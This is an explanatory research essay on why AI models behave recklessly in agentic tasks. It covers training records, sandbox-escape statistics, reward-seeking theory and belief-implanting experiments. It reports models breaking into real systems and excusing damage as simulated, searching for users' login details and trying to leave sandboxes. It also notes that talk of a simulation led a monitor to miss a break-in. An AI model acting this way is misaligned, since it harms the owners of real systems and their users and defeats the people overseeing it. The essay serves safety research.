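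An unreleased research model fits the false-belief version better. It reasoned for about 50,000 tokens (pieces of words) about whether its internet was real, and wrongly decided that it was in a complete replica. Much later it recognized a real company and stopped. When Anthropic replayed that moment, the model stopped within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. It always stopped when a sentence was added to its reasoning saying that the systems were real, and never stopped when the added sentence said they were simulated.

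The behavior of the other two models did not depend on the idea that they were in a simulation. Claude Opus 4.7 identified its target as a real company but inferred that the company had agreed to take part, since its name nearly matched the fictional one and its site was reachable. More signs that the company was real did not change the model's behavior. A notice denying permission cut the share of replays in which the model engaged the site from about 69% to 23%, and a firm note from the operator cut it to zero. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 also never described its surroundings as simulated, but treated the machines it found as part of the exercise.

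The hypothesis could be extended to cover these cases, but they give it little support because it is so easy to extend. For example, if everything a model could reach during training was part of the exercise, the model might learn that it is allowed to use anything it can reach.

### What the training records show

In about 0.025% of Mythos 5's reinforcement learning episodes, the model excused reckless, dishonest or destructive behavior on the grounds that its surroundings were simulated. These episodes were concentrated in computer-use tasks, some of which had a flaw that made the intended solution impossible. Anthropic found no definitive root cause, but hypothesized that models trained largely in simulations may tend to conclude that they are in one whenever they are uncertain.

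If the rewards had taught the model this excuse, it should have become more common during training, but in the affected family of tasks it fell from 0.65% of episodes early on to 0.14% late in training. The model could still expect damage to be unreal without writing that down. A result from Claude Opus 5 is harder to reconcile with the hypothesis. Anthropic built 12 scenarios to provoke biased reasoning and graded the responses from 1 (best) to 10. Opus 5's median score improved from 5 early in reinforcement learning to 1 by the middle, even though many of its training environments were also simulated.

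The best causal evidence concerns a different part of the training mix, Anthropic's "alignment environments". In some of these, a legitimate barrier makes an ordinary task impossible, and the model earns reward only for accepting failure. Anthropic trained one version of Mythos 5 with early forms of these environments and another without them. The version without them also had a new penalty for unnecessary clarifying questions. Employees found that version much more usable, and Anthropic released it.

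Anthropic later took a checkpoint from midway through training and trained it further with a broader set of alignment environments. The median score for biased reasoning fell from 6 at the checkpoint to 2 in this new branch, compared with 4 in the released Mythos 5, which came from the same checkpoint. Anthropic now calls leaving the environments out a mistake. It has since expanded them and fixed or removed many of the flawed tasks that encouraged bad behavior.

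This supports the idea that the mix of tasks affects how careful a language model is. It provides little evidence about whether simulated damage causes carelessness, because the model improved when it was rewarded for stopping, even though the damage was still simulated.

The assessment therefore fits the hypothesis, but no better than it fits a simpler one, that training had taught the models to finish tasks almost regardless of the consequences. Two further results favor the simpler explanation. A reminder of the exercise's limits stopped Mythos 5 in 90% of replays when it was the last thing the model had read, but in only 40% when the model had taken three more turns since. A prior about the world should not weaken in three turns. When Anthropic gave the research model a way to end an impossible task without penalty, the model always quit within four turns of losing its original target.

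A developer could test the hypothesis directly by training two copies of a model on the same simulated tasks, with damage lowering the score of only one copy. If the unpenalized copy became more reckless on new systems that it believed to be real, simulated training would be the likely cause. In the meantime, another incident may provide some evidence. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Mythos 5 also took unauthorized actions during tests by the UK AI Security Institute, whose testers had deliberately given it internet access.

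### How often models act recklessly

Developers report such behavior in system cards, the documents that accompany new models. Anthropic's earlier cards had described milder cases, including one in which Claude Mythos Preview used low-level access to running programs to search for users' login details. After the break-ins, Anthropic built simulations of those situations and added them to its standard pre-release tests. One is a security exercise that a model can solve only by going outside the permitted area. Another is a set of ordinary programming tasks that a model can't finish without testing or crossing the boundary of its sandbox.

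| Model | Severely harmful act in the security exercise | Tried to leave the sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

The rank correlation between the two columns is zero, whereas the models should rank similarly in both if each had a single level of caution. Mythos 5.1, for example, never tried to leave its sandbox but did something severely harmful in a third of the security exercises. These models seem to have learned separate lessons for different situations, which a designer hoping to set one general prior about danger would have to explain.

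The absolute rates are uncertain because the automated tester was trying to provoke bad behavior. In every harmful run of the security exercise, the model also correctly treated at least part of the situation as fake, so the test can't show how it would treat a system it had good reason to think was real.

A tester also cannot simply read the model's expectations in its reasoning. Anthropic ran one of its monitors, a language model that looks for dangerous behavior, on the record of the Mythos 5 break-in. The monitor flagged about 50% of actions when it saw only the actions and their results, but about 1% when it could also read the reasoning, because Mythos 5's talk of a simulation led the monitor to treat the break-in as simulated too.

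### Teaching expectations through text

Instead of changing the practice environments, a developer could try to instill expectations through text. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested this by training 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch on text with varying amounts of discussion of AI behavior. The models behaved worse when the text included more synthetic documents about misaligned AI, while adding more about well-behaved AI reduced their misalignment score from 45% to 9%. Later training weakened both effects but did not remove them.

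This persistence is encouraging for a designer who wants caution to survive later training. However, the documents were about how AI systems behave, so a model could learn from them that AIs are careful without learning which actions do lasting damage. Whether documents about real accidents would make a model expect real damage is a separate question.

Developers can also add beliefs to a finished model through synthetic document finetuning, which trains the model on many generated documents that take some claim for granted. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) used this method to train models to believe that the grader, which assigns rewards in training, would reward one behavior and that users or developers wanted another. They then checked which behavior the models chose.

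Apollo Research, an AI safety organization that worked on the study with OpenAI, reports that the implanted beliefs shifted the behavior of the open model gpt-oss-120b toward the grader's preferences by an average of 33%. The shift was 86% in a version trained to reward-hack, meaning to earn rewards in ways its designers did not intend. The researchers also tested OpenAI's o3 at different stages of one reinforcement learning run without safety training, and the later versions sided more with the grader.

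vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried to replicate this effect on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, but did not find it. In both studies the documents came after the reinforcement learning, so neither shows whether an implanted belief would survive further reinforcement learning.

In these results, a belief about what the grader wants changed what models did. In the edited records of the Mythos 5 incident, evidence that a target was real changed what a different model said but left its actions almost unchanged. The experiments differ in too many ways for a firm conclusion, but this contrast is what one would expect if training gives weight to rewards and little to harm. In that case, implanting the belief that damage is real might produce a model that talks about damage more often without causing less of it.

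Text may still help by giving reinforcement learning something to work with. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) follows the spread of traits in small language models with the Price equation, which comes from evolutionary biology and relates a trait's growth to its covariance with success, in this case reward. If a share $p$ of attempts show a trait, and those attempts earn $r_1$ on average while the others earn $r_0$, the covariance is

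$$p\,(1-p)\,(r_1 - r_0).$$

The trait can spread without earning reward itself if it tends to accompany actions that do. Disregard for damage could spread this way in sandboxes where the boldest attempts finish the most tasks. A trait that no attempt shows can't spread, because $p$ is zero. If caution raises the average reward by 0.1, the covariance is about 0.001 when 1% of attempts are cautious and 0.025 when half are, so the pressure toward caution is 25 times as strong. The small models in the key-and-hammer game had the same problem when they seldom tried the hammer. Geodesic, a research group that studies how a model's condition before reinforcement learning affects what it learns, describes "rich-get-richer" dynamics in a toy model. Training on cautious text before reinforcement learning could therefore matter even if its direct effect on behavior is modest.

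### More variety may favor reward-seeking

The evidence on generalization suggested training agents on many different dangerous tasks rather than a few repeated ones. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, complicates this advice with a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more or less common. The framework predicts that, with the same amount of computing power, more varied training favors strategies that work across environments, including seeking reward.

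Suppose a developer can run 100,000 attempts. Dividing them among 10 environments gives each one 10,000, enough for the model to learn a good deal about that environment's particular dangers, while dividing them among 1,000 gives each one only 100. In both cases, all 100,000 attempts give the model practice at working out what the grader rewards.

*Physics of RL* develops the idea in a toy model. In each environment, the expected reward is

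$$R = p\,s_{\text{seek}} + (1-p)\,s_{\text{local}},$$

where $p$ is now the probability that the model reasons about how to get reward, $s_{\text{seek}}$ is what it earns when it does, and $s_{\text{local}}$ is what it earns through skills specific to that environment. If reward-seeking starts with an advantage and transfers well while local skills don't, it takes over once there are enough environments. The rarer it is at the start, the more environments this takes, and the relationship is roughly a straight line on logarithmic axes. Each tenfold drop in the starting probability therefore multiplies the number of environments required by about the same factor. These results come from a model with strong simplifying assumptions, so they show how variety could favor reward-seeking without showing how much variety real training would need.

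Reward-seeking would be hard to notice in a collection of dangerous tasks. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, distinguishes it from reward hacking with the example of a model that could fake the results of a software test but refrains because a grader would probably catch it. Similarly, a reward-seeker would leave every dangerous button alone in training if pressing it lost reward, so it would score the same as a model that had learned to expect harm. In deployment, it might press the button if it concluded that nobody was grading it, or that the grader rewarded only finishing the task.

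The best reply to this prediction is that variety favors anything that carries over between tasks, and caution can carry over too. Accepting a legitimate barrier earns the reward in all of Anthropic's impossible tasks, regardless of subject. The branch of Mythos 5 that trained on a broader set of alignment environments also reasoned with less bias in scenarios outside its training. Designers can use text or demonstrations to make caution common before reinforcement learning begins, and they can remove flawed tasks where studying the grader earns more reward than careful work. The prediction also assumes a fixed amount of computing power, but a developer who uses more can add attempts along with new tasks and keep the amount of practice per task the same.

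When the grader always penalizes harm, a developer still can't tell a cautious model from a reward-seeker by their rewards, because both earn the maximum. Højmark and colleagues' method suggests a separate test. The developer would train one copy of the finished model on documents in which the grader approves of stopping at signs of danger, and another on documents in which it approves of continuing. If the model had learned to avoid harm, both copies should behave much the same. If the second copy became reckless, the model would have learned mainly about the grader from the dangerous tasks.
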